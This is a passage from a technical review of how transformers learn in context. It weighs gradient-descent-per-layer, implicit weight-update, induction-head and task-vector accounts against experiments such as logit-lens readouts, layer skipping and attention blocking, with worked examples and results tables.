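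Softmax is close to the exponential kernel, but it also divides by the sum of $K(x_j, x)$ over the demonstrations. The step size therefore depends on the query, so the update is not strictly gradient descent with one learning rate for the whole function.

A transformer could combine kernels by using different attention heads. Cheng and colleagues trained a network with one linear and one exponential head per layer. It did as well as the better single-head network on linear data and on exponential data, and it beat both single-head networks on a mixture. But they retrained the network for each kind of data, so the experiment doesn't show that a network with fixed weights can match its kernel to the prompt.

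They prove that if the layers leave the inputs unchanged, the construction is a stationary point of the training loss, where the gradient is zero. Without that restriction, the stationary point they describe alternates functional steps with transformations of the inputs, as GD++ does for linear attention. They report that small networks consistently learned both solutions. These networks again receive each input and its label in a single token and train only on such prompts.

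In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) study classification, which brings the idea closer to tasks like sorting film reviews. Suppose the implicit model starts by giving each of $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$. One functional gradient step on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, then adds to each class's score the total similarity between the query and that class's demonstrations. A single softmax attention layer can compute this step, with a step size that shrinks when many demonstrations lie near the query. In trained one-layer models, they found evidence of the constructed solutions for both linear and softmax attention. Softmax did better on hard versions of the task, and both the kernel's shape and the adaptive step size contributed.

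One step of this kind is a vote among similar examples, which would fit Narnoli and Surdeanu's finding that prompted language models behave more like a nearest-neighbour method than like logistic regression. A second step would be harder to build. With squared error, the residual is the label minus the current prediction, and attention can update it by addition. With cross-entropy, it is the label minus the current class probabilities, which require another softmax, over classes instead of tokens, at every demonstration. The feed-forward part might compute this softmax, but Dragutinović and colleagues study only one layer.

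Deutch and colleagues suggest that the resemblance to functional gradient descent could justify their layer-causal rule. Both use an error available at the current layer. But functional gradient descent does not change the transformer's weights, so it belongs with the step-per-layer view and does not support the idea that a prompt fine-tunes the model.

### Rewriting a prompt as a weight change

The exact rewriting by Dherin and colleagues does change the transformer's weights, at least on paper. Take one transformer block and leave out the residual connections. Let $a$ be the attention output at the query without the demonstrations, $a_C$ the output with them, and $W$ the first matrix of the feed-forward part. We want a change $M$ that makes the block treat $a$ as if it were $a_C$:

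$$(W + M)\,a = W a_C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M a = W(a_C - a)$$

Many matrices satisfy this. Dherin and colleagues choose the one with the smallest sum of squared entries:

$$M = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

Multiplying the matrix by $a$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W(a_C - a)$, as required. The matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, and it maps any vector perpendicular to $a$ to zero. The construction only requires $a$ to be nonzero. With residual connections, the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward part, so $a_C - a$ must also be added to the block's final bias.

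For stacked blocks, the same formula applies to each block from the bottom up, using that block's own $W$, $a$ and $a_C$. In a ten-layer regression transformer, Dherin and colleagues found that the block outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

The blocks in the language model Gemma have no bias to absorb the second change, so Goldwaser and colleagues put it into a vector that rescales each block's output. This requires dividing by numbers that can be close to zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, the altered Gemma chose the same next token as the prompted one only 87.5% of the time. A more stable version of the update raised this to 100%.

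Goldwaser and colleagues also varied the layer at which the weight changes begin. Changing only the last layer caused numerical trouble, but changing a few layers at the top worked almost as well as changing all of them. Since the effect of the same prompt can be spread over every layer or placed entirely near the top, we cannot infer from the weight changes where in the stack a model learns from its demonstrations.

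### A new patch for every query

The formula for $M$ contains $a$ and $a_C$, and both depend on the query. Suppose $W$ is the row (2, 1), and consider three queries:

| Attention output without demonstrations | With demonstrations | Target for the first feed-forward unit | Exact new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 3 | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | (2, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | (3, 2) |

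The weights for the first query give the second query a value of 1, the same as it would get with no demonstrations. The first two queries require the row (3, 3), which would give the third a value of 6, so no single row fits all three. The least-squares compromise, (2.67, 2.67), misses each target by 1/3.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) deliberately makes this compromise, deriving a single "thought patch" that minimises the squared error over a set of representative examples. Dherin and colleagues did the same with a one-layer regression transformer, fitting the patch to between 1 and 100 queries. The patch overfitted when there were few queries, but as the number grew, its error on new queries approached its error on the fitted ones.

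Only this approximate patch resembles fine-tuning, and how well it works depends on the model and the prompt. The exact version would hold no matter what the model had learned.

### Which loss goes down?

Dherin and colleagues add the context one token at a time to describe the rewriting as a learning process. Let $W_i$ be the weights that replace the first $i$ tokens. The difference between $W_{i+1}$ and $W_i$ measures what token $i+1$ adds to the attention output, and it is zero if that token has no effect. They write each difference as a gradient step with learning rate $1/\|a\|^2$, where $a$ is the attention output for the query alone.

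Any series of additive changes can take this form, so calling it "gradient descent" doesn't help predict where the weights will end up. The loss is linear in the weights, so it has no minimum, and it changes with each new token. A prompt with wrong labels, or no labels, would yield the same kind of descent. Dherin and colleagues note that the dynamics exist for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. However, in the special case described earlier, linear attention with suitable weights and a single linear layer, the steps do follow the gradient of the squared error on the demonstrations.

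The individual steps also depend on how the prompt's effect is divided into weight updates. In an appendix, Dherin and colleagues give an alternative that moves the tokens' effects into the weights one at a time, starting with the first token, while the rest of the prompt stays in place. The final output for the query is the same, but the intermediate weights are generally different. One forward pass can therefore be described as at least two different sequences of training updates, although the model does not carry out either of them.

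Innocenti and Achour unintentionally show how little the identity requires. Their version covers every position in the prompt, not only the last. With a suitable patch, the query alone can produce the output the model gave at, say, the third demonstration. The algebra works for any two vectors, as long as one of them is non-zero.

An identity that holds for every network cannot be evidence that a particular network learns by gradient descent, because it would hold whether the layers took gradient steps, copied labels or did nothing useful. Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge that the possibility of such compression does not imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

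### Measuring the updates

The updates can still contain information, because their size and direction depend on the model. Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads the prompt one token at a time. The identity still held, but the changes from one token to the next stayed unstable as the prompt grew, whereas with attention they shrank towards zero. This result distinguishes the two architectures, but it is weak evidence for gradient descent, because any method that settles on an answer will change less and less as examples accumulate.

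Innocenti and Achour compared updates across the blocks of a five-layer transformer trained on regression. For a given prompt, the similarities between the updates for different tokens formed much the same pattern in every block, but the updates for the last token showed no consistent alignment from one block to another. This lack of alignment does not rule out repeated steps on the same problem, because each block's update contains that block's own matrix $W$. Two blocks could take the same step on an implicit model and still have unrelated weight changes, because they store the same quantity in different directions.

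The most relevant experiment compares the implicit updates with real fine-tuning. Dherin and colleagues gave a growing prompt to a one-layer transformer trained on regression and computed the exact weight change for a query. They also fine-tuned the feed-forward matrix on the same examples, one at a time, with a tuned learning rate. The test loss fell similarly under both, and the two sets of weight changes remained highly aligned. Dherin and colleagues take this as evidence that the implicit updates follow a task-relevant objective even with softmax attention.

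The experiment used a single layer, however, so no higher layers could send error signals down to the block. It therefore did not test the case in which prompting and fine-tuning should differ most. The inputs had just two dimensions, and the network had trained only on regression. Dherin and colleagues also describe no comparison with an untrained network. The exact updates exist in such a network too, but any alignment with fine-tuning could come only from the architecture and the data.

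## Different jobs at different layers

In the accounts so far, every layer does roughly the same job: a gradient step, a Newton iteration, or an update to the layer's own weights. But the layers could also do different jobs in sequence, each producing what the next one uses. Much of the evidence for this comes from pretrained language models, whereas the evidence for repeated steps comes mainly from small networks trained on regression.

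### A circuit that needs two layers

The best-understood example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. If a story mentions Mira Voss and "Mira" appears again a page later, an induction head raises the probability that "Voss" comes next.

This takes two heads in different layers. In the lower layer, a previous-token head at "Voss" attends one position back and records in the residual stream that the previous token was "Mira". In the higher layer, the induction head's query at the second "Mira" matches this record, so the head attends to "Voss" and copies it to the output.

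With only one layer, the key at "Voss" would contain just that token and its position, so nothing would mark it as the token after "Mira". The second "Mira" could attend to the first, but in a GPT-style model the first "Mira" has no information about what follows it.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that one layer can do this job only if the product of its number of heads, its width and its bits of numerical precision grows in proportion to the length of the input. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. The proof uses a sequence of bits in which a marker precedes one bit, and the model must output that bit at the last token. In a single layer, what each bit adds to the attention sum depends only on the bit and its position, not on where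 the marker is, so the sum has to preserve every bit.

Stacked gradient steps also depend on order, because each step works on the residuals left by the previous one. But the layers that carry them out can be identical, while the two layers of an induction circuit do different things. One exception is the layer that joined labels to inputs in von Oswald and colleagues' networks, which worked much like a previous-token head. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove that training a simplified two-layer transformer stays within only a 19-dimensional subspace of its weight space, and find that three of these dimensions account for the circuit's emergence. Their theory addresses how layers come to do different jobs, whereas the convergence proofs for several gradient steps all cover models that apply one layer repeatedly.

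Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argue that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in large models. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved suddenly early on, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too, and disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, they describe their evidence as mainly correlational. They measure in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Repeated names and phrases lower the loss at the later token, so the measure covers much more than learning a task from demonstrations.

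*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides causal evidence from somewhat larger models. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance, and severely weakened a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. However, the task was to predict synthetic token sequences, which is close to what induction heads do by definition.

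Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads also match items that are alike but not identical. In the film prompt, such a head could compare the third review with the earlier ones and copy the label of the more similar review. This is very close to a single gradient step from zero, which adds up the labels weighted by similarity. So for one layer, "induction head" and "gradient step" can describe nearly the same computation. The accounts differ about the layers above. In gradient descent, those layers subtract the current predictions from the labels and take another step using the difference, whereas a head that has copied an answer leaves no such difference to work on.

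### A task in one vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, propose that language models divide in-context learning into two stages. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the lower layers would turn the demonstrations into a vector at the last arrow, and the upper layers would apply that vector to "Corn". They tested this as follows:

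1. Run the model on the demonstrations with a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and save the vector at the last arrow after some layer $L$.
2. Run the model on "Corn →" without demonstrations.
3. At layer $L$ of this second run, overwrite the arrow's vector with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.

The saved vector cannot contain the answer for "Corn", because the model had not received that word. Hendel and colleagues tried 18 tasks on seven models with between 2.8 and 30 billion weights, choosing $L$ on separate examples. The inserted vector preserved around 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with demonstrations. Here are some of the results for LLaMA-13B:

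| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| English to French | 15% | 70% | 84% |
| Last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 15% | 79% | 87% |

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They gave a model demonstrations with shuffled labels, replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over correctly labeled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They defined the function vector as the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects (ten heads in GPT-J). These heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the labels of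 the demonstrations.

Todd and colleagues added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way up the model, instead of overwriting the stream. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so 100% would be full recovery.

| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled labels | With function vector |
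|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After the words 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x in 1.5% of cases without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it. Adding a function vector in the late layers had much less effect, and Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors trigger nonlinear computation in the layers after the one where they are added.

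### What the upper layers still need

In the gradient descent constructions, every step uses the demonstrations. But Hendel and colleagues' second run has no demonstrations, and the upper layers still produce mostly correct answers. So on these tasks, most of what the model learns from the demonstrations must already be in the vector at layer $L$.

To test whether the upper layers still use the demonstrations when they can, Hendel and colleagues left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another. When the demonstrations showed the next letter in the alphabet and the vector was for capital letters, the model gave the capital letter 77% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 78% and 95% of the time. If the upper layers were still fitting a model to the demonstrations, we would expect them to pull the answer back towards the demonstrated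 task.

A task vector could still result from several gradient steps in the lower layers, but not from the steps in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. In that construction, the query token holds a prediction for its own input and never the weights of the implicit model. Given the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a dummy query of 3, the query token would hold a number close to 6 after several layers. Moving that number to a new query of 5 would give 6 instead of 10. Hendel and colleagues' vectors work for new queries, so they must contain something more like the weight, 2. Zhang and Cao's construction meets this requirement because its last token carries the current weights from layer to layer.

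Accuracy with the vector peaked at a similar layer in all three LLaMA models, even though they have 32, 40 and 60 layers. If the layers below the peak were taking gradient steps, the larger models did not use their extra layers to take more of them. The tasks were simple, though, and may not have needed more steps.

### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Most of these tasks, such as naming capitals, are familiar from pretraining. The model may only have to recognise which one the prompt demonstrates, and this doesn't require fitting anything. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied this in small transformers trained from scratch. With three training tasks, the residual stream in the middle layers was approximately

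$$h \approx \mu + \sum_k \beta_k \theta_k + \nu$$

where $\mu$ is an average vector, $\theta_k$ is the task vector of task $k$, and $\nu$ depends on the current token. The weights $\beta_k$ add up to one and closely matched the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each task given the prompt so far. If two tasks are equally common and the demonstrations are nine times as probable under one of them, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Replacing the weights with randomly chosen ones moved the predictions towards the corresponding mixture, so the vectors affect the output.

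Bayesian updating can also be described as optimization, because it gives the same weights as one step of exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies weights instead of adding to them. But that step needs only the total log-probability of the demonstrations under each task, so no later layer has to repeat it.

When Yan and colleagues trained on many more tasks, the networks also learned to handle tasks outside the training set, and they used a different part of the residual stream for them. On regression, deleting the directions of the main task vectors removed 84% of the benefit of context on the main tasks without hurting performance on new ones. Deleting the other directions removed 85% of the benefit on new tasks but only 3% on the main ones. The networks may therefore use optimization only for new tasks, though Yan and colleagues do not identify the algorithm that handles them.

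Twelve pretrained models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights showed a similar pattern. Familiar word tasks were most visible at mid-depth in all of them except Gemma-3-4B. Unnatural variants of the tasks stayed nearly perpendicular to the familiar task vectors. This part of the study was observational. The description also did not fit a small transformer trained on sequences with hidden nested brackets. Its residual stream encoded the whole history of brackets instead of settling into a task vector.

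*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an optimization account. It models the task representation as the result of ridge regression in a small number of relevant directions. In Llama-3-8B, copying 68–73 of the 4,096 dimensions from a run with good demonstrations restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost with corrupted ones, and copying the rest restored none. The result is consistent with a regression estimate, but gradient descent, Newton's method and a direct formula can all reach the same estimate. In the paper's model, the estimate is also the mean of a Bayesian posterior, so the result cannot distinguish the Bayesian account from the optimization account either.

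### A vector that acts like one demonstration

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) place the optimization after the task vector instead of before it. They analyse linear transformers whose prompts have separate tokens for input, arrow and label. At the critical points they describe, the first layer joins each input to its label and writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations at every arrow. The remaining layers run GD++. If one of these sums is inserted into an empty prompt, those layers treat it as a single demonstration.

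This leads to a testable prediction. If the single demonstration has input $u$ and label $v$, a gradient step from zero gives a multiple of the matrix $vu^\top$, whose output is always a multiple of $v$. Now take a task that goes both ways, such as changing "a" to "A" and "B" to "b". The matrix would have to turn a vector $x$ into $y$ and also $y$ into $x$. Both would then be multiples of $v$, and the matrix can swap them only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations:

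| Task | One way: demonstrations | One way: task vector | Both ways: demonstrations | Both ways: task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |

The exceptions also fit. Task vectors reached 98% on copying letters, where $y = x$, and 73% on antonyms, where $y$ may be close to $-x$. But the failures have a simpler explanation. The vector comes from the arrow after a query, so it may record which direction that query required. A vector taken after a lower-case letter would then encode "make it a capital", which would be right for about half of the new queries.

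Dong and colleagues also measured which attention connections mattered for the loss in a pretrained language model. At layer 10, each label attended mainly to its own pair. At layer 12, the last arrow attended broadly to the labels. Inserting the vector worked best at layer 13. These results support a sequence of joining, summing and applying, but they are not evidence that the layers above run gradient descent, as those layers do in the linear model.

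Some tasks don't fit into one vector. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted task vectors from Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations worked better, so the vectors accumulate evidence. On two counting tasks, the models improved with more demonstrations, but vectors from 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of that accuracy. When a prompt required several different subtasks in a row, the vector usually supported only the first.

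The vectors also appeared mainly at the colon just before the answer, although a simple classifier could identify the task from almost any formatting token after the first demonstration. In these cases, the vector is more like an instruction for the next output than a complete model fitted to the demonstrations.

### Preprocessing, then optimization

Different jobs and repeated steps can also coexist in one network. Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024), in *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, trained transformers on sparse regression, where at most four of the 16 input features affect the label. They disabled one head at a time and measured how much the error rose. All the heads mattered in the first layer, but a single head dominated in each later layer. A network that kept all the first-layer heads but only one head in each later layer performed almost as well after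 some further training.

They propose that the first layer estimates how relevant each feature is. For feature $j$ it computes

$$r_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}\,y_i$$

and multiplies that feature by $r_j$ in every token, including the query. The later layers then run gradient descent on the rescaled inputs. Suppose the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have the label 2. Then $r_1$ is 2 and $r_2$ is 0, so both inputs become (2, 0) and gradient descent can use only the first feature. Chen, Zhao and Zou prove that a linear transformer can do this with one head per feature in the first layer and a single head in each later one.

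Both stages compute gradients. A gradient step from zero weights with a learning rate of 1 would add exactly $r_j$ to the weight on feature $j$. The first layer computes this step but uses it to rescale the inputs rather than to make a prediction. Gradient descent on the rescaled inputs is equivalent to preconditioned gradient descent on the original ones, with the step for feature $j$ multiplied by $r_j^2$. Unlike in GD++, the preconditioning depends on the labels as well as the inputs.

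With more demonstrations than features, inputs of equal variance and suitable settings, the error falls roughly as $s/n$, where $s$ is the number of relevant features. For plain gradient descent, least squares and ridge regression, it falls no faster than $d/n$, where $d$ is the total number of features. With four relevant features out of 16, this is a fourfold advantage, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the theorem requires $n$ to be at least of the order $t^2 s^3 d^{2/3}$ for $t$ gradient steps, or about 400 demonstrations for a single step in this example.

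Chen, Zhao and Zou looked for preprocessing in the trained networks by running gradient descent on the first layer's output, outside the network. The error was lower when that layer had four or eight heads than when it had one. So the first layer does seem to make the data easier to fit, but this does not show that it computes the $r_j$. For the later layers, they rely mainly on earlier work on gradient descent in transformers. One dominant head per layer would also fit GD++, which needs only one.

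### How sudden is the change?

If a task vector appeared abruptly at one layer, it would be hard to explain as the result of steady descent over many layers, but accuracy can make the change look more abrupt than it is. In the earlier example of one gradient step per layer, the predictions for a correct answer of 6 are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625. If predictions are rounded to the nearest whole number, only the fourth layer is right, although the error halves at each layer. Accuracy after inserting a vector may also be low at a low layer because the vector is incomplete, or at a high layer because too few layers remain to apply it.

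The best layer for inserting a vector depends partly on how researchers obtain it. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained task vectors directly instead of extracting them, and the trained vectors worked at any layer. The model mainly rotated vectors from early layers towards directions relevant to the task, and mainly lengthened those from later layers. Yang, Cho and colleagues describe this process as largely linear, which is in some tension with Todd and colleagues' view that the vectors trigger nonlinear computation.

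The best evidence for repeated steps comes from small networks trained on regression, where the task vector becomes less distinct as depth increases. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the vector mostly at the second layer of a three-layer network trained on linear regression and at the third layer of a six-layer network trained on sine functions. With four or more layers on linear regression, no single layer stood out. This fits the gradual progress that Fu and colleagues measured from layer to layer. A sharp division between learning a task and applying it may therefore be typical of language models on familiar tasks, but not of transformers in general.

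Training can also impose the division. Yang, Lin and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards eight-layer networks for forming a usable task vector at a chosen layer. Inserting the vector into these networks worked almost as well as giving them the demonstrations, provided the chosen layer was not too early, while networks trained without the term made nearly random predictions. Both kinds of network learned about equally well from ordinary prompts, so comparing their accuracy on those prompts would not have been enough to tell which kind had the task vector.

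## Tests that could separate the accounts

Measurements inside a pretrained model should differ if its layers take gradient steps rather than run a faster optimizer or do different jobs. For the first three accounts in the table, a harder prompt is one with a larger condition number.

| Account | Layer readouts | Tokens of the demonstrations | Skipping, swapping or repeating layers | Harder prompts |
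|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step per layer | Error shrinks by a steady factor | Hold the part of each label not yet predicted | Skipping costs one step, swapping almost nothing, repeating helps | Predictions settle much higher up |
| Momentum | Error shrinks faster and may overshoot | Also hold a velocity | Similar, but order matters if layers differ | Predictions settle somewhat higher up |
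| Second-order method | Each layer helps more than the last | Hold residuals, transformed inputs or both | Skipping one layer loses half the correct digits | Predictions settle slightly higher up |
| Implicit fine-tuning | Match a fine-tuned model's readouts at each layer | Need not hold residuals | Same damage as in a fine-tuned model | No clear prediction |
| Different jobs | Little progress, then a quick rise | Matter only until the model has extracted the task | Damage depends on the layer, and order matters | No change unless the task needs more stages |

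The entries on skipping and swapping follow from the algebra of regression. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, two gradient steps with learning rates $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ leave $(1-\eta_1\lambda)(1-\eta_2\lambda)$ of the error, in either order. With the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and four layers that each halve the error, skipping one layer raises the remaining error from 6.25% to 12.5%. Four Newton iterations leave 0.0015%, and skipping one raises this 256-fold, to 0.39%. These contrasts will be less clear in real models, because some layers also have to compute features or join labels to inputs, and skipping one of those harms predictions whichever account is correct.

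### Layer readouts

The simplest readout is the logit lens, which uses the model's own output matrix, as in Deutch and colleagues' layer-causal rule. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied it to GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models running on ordinary text. The readout moved very little towards the final prediction in the first half of the layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found the same in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths questions from the GSM8K test. The readout's five most probable tokens increasingly overlapped with the final five from about the middle of the model.

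Improvement by a steady factor per layer would look different, but the logit lens may miss good predictions in the lower layers, because a layer can hold a prediction in a form that the output matrix cannot use yet. The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), therefore trains a separate translator for each layer, much as Fu and colleagues retrained a readout for every layer of their regression model.

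Trained readouts have the opposite weakness, since they can extract information that the model has not turned into a prediction. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) used both trained classifiers and the logit lens on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Broadly, the trained classifiers did best in the middle layers, while logit-lens accuracy rose towards the end. Any claim about the layer at which a model "has" the answer therefore depends on the readout used.

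Neither of these experiments was about demonstrations, but *From Compression to Expression* (2025) studied few-shot prompts. It describes a first stage in which the model progressively extracts the task from the demonstrations and a second in which it expresses the task in the prediction. The different-jobs account predicts this order, although the gradual first stage could still involve optimization.

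### Why gradual refinement is not enough

Lad and colleagues describe an older idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, that each layer moves the hidden state in a direction that lowers the model's next-token loss. Gradient descent on an implicit model lowers a different loss, the error on the demonstrations. Predictions also improve from layer to layer on ordinary text, where there are no demonstrations to fit.

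The shape of the curve reveals little about how the layers produce it. Suppose every layer halves the current prediction and adds 3, without attending to the prompt. Starting from 0, the predictions are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. The earlier stack of gradient steps on (1, 2) and (2, 4) gave the same predictions for the query 3.

Changing the demonstrations to (1, 3) and (2, 6) would distinguish this imitation from gradient descent, which would now approach 9. But a model that looked up the right answer early and then moved towards it gradually would also pass. A better test keeps the rule and changes the curvature. With (0.5, 1) and (1, 2), the right answer is still 6, but each gradient step now removes an eighth of the error instead of half. There is no reason to expect a lookup to slow down in this way.

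Averaging is another rival explanation. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) measured the angle between the hidden states of neighbouring layers. The first and last layers turned the state by nearly a right angle, while most middle layers turned it by similar small angles. An ensemble of layers that average their estimates would also produce similar small updates. Across models, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth, as squared error does when more independent estimates are averaged. If every layer halved the error, going from 12 to 24 layers would divide it by 4,096 rather than by two. The comparison isn't decisive, since gradient descent also slows to something like a power law when the curvatures span a wide range.

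### Removing, swapping and repeating layers

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, without retraining. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic, but in the middle of the network, swapping two layers did even less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the operations commute. The tuned lens paper had also found that the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

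Gradient steps commute, so these results fit the step-per-layer view. They fit an ensemble equally well because no single member has much effect on the output. They are also weak evidence against Newton's method, since a model can lose half of its correct digits and still choose the same word.

Csordás and colleagues ran a more informative version on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the upper half had hardly any effect, except for a few layers at the very top. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, skipping an update at the demonstrations' tokens would change what the query receives from them. So if Llama takes such steps at all, it probably takes them in its lower half. But the experiment used maths problems rather than lists of demonstrations, and the results might differ for few-shot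 prompts.

In much of that lower half, a layer's update points partly against the existing stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. Subtracting a prediction from a label would produce this pattern, but so would removing anything else the model no longer needs. The measurement also covers the entire stream, and the difference between label and prediction could be a tiny part of it.

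The evidence on repeating layers comes from "depth-grown" models, which start training with few layers and gain more when engineers duplicate the middle ones. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that running the middle blocks again at test time raised accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks, at most doubling it, although the models had never trained with repetition. Extra gradient steps would help in the same way. But these layers began as copies of one another, so the result may not hold for an ordinary model.

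### Blocking attention to the demonstrations

In *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) tested up to which layer models still need access to the examples in their prompt. They gave models five examples of translation between English and French, then blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer upward. In a separate experiment, they removed attention to all tokens in one layer at a time.

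| Model | Layers | Demonstrations no longer needed from about | Attention in any single layer dispensable from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | layer 25 | layer 15 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | layers 15–20 | layer 26 |
| Llama 7B | 32 | layer 14 into English, 18 into French | layer 20 |

The upper layers of Llama therefore do not take useful steps on the demonstrations in this task, but they still use attention. When Sia and colleagues also blocked attention to the sentence to be translated, the models needed access to the input for many more layers, and GPT-Neo and Llama never fully regained their original performance. This result agrees with the experiments in which a task vector replaced the demonstrations partway through the layers.

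GPT-Neo differed from the other models. Removing attention in any single layer between 15 and 25 did little harm to its performance, but blocking the demonstrations in all of these layers together still lowered it. The use of the demonstrations seems to be spread across these layers, as it would be with repeated steps or an ensemble.

In the middle of each model, letting one more layer attend to the demonstrations could raise the translation score by more than 20 BLEU points (BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, out of 100). This looks more like task recognition than steady gradient descent, though a score for whole translations can jump even if the underlying change is gradual. These models had also largely learned to translate in pretraining.

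Combining this method with layer readouts gives a sharper test than either alone. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the query's prediction stops changing once the query can no longer attend to the demonstrations. In the earlier example, blocking them from the third layer upward leaves the answer at 4.5, the same as the readout after layer 2. Accuracy with blocking and readout accuracy should therefore rise together. In language models they apparently don't. Llama 7B no longer needs the demonstrations after about its midpoint, but logit-lens predictions in similar models only start to improve around there. These two results come from different models and tasks, and the delay could arise because the logit lens misses a prediction that is already present. Testing this would require measuring both accuracies on the same prompts with a trained readout.

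### Harder prompts and deeper models

A fixed stack of gradient steps runs all its layers on every prompt, so on harder prompts the prediction should settle at a later layer or have a larger error at the final layer. Gatmiry and colleagues note that plain gradient descent needs a number of layers proportional to the condition number, so the effect should be large.

Csordás and colleagues looked for something similar with a "depth score", the average layer position, weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, or with the number of facts that a question from the MQuAKE dataset requires the model to chain together. They used 20 examples per level. This is evidence against models relying more on later layers for harder questions, but difficulty here means the number of reasoning steps. A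 regression prompt can be badly conditioned without requiring a chain of reasoning, and the depth score would not necessarily reflect that kind of difficulty.

Researchers trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps. If every layer in both models took a gradient step of the same size, we would expect the small model's last layer to resemble layer 28 of the large one, which would then take 20 more steps. The deeper model could have learned a smaller learning rate, but then its extra layers would bring it little closer to the solution, which removes most of the reason for having them.

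Transformers can learn to use depth more flexibly. When Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million weights from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation used more layers, especially if the models weren't also trained to predict the question text. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of data mostly did not produce this pattern. The fixed use of depth may therefore come from pretraining on general text. If so, results from regression-trained transformers would be a poor guide to language models.

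### Language models with looped layers

If pretraining on text favours iterative optimization anywhere, it should be in looped language models, which have to reuse whatever their repeated block computes.

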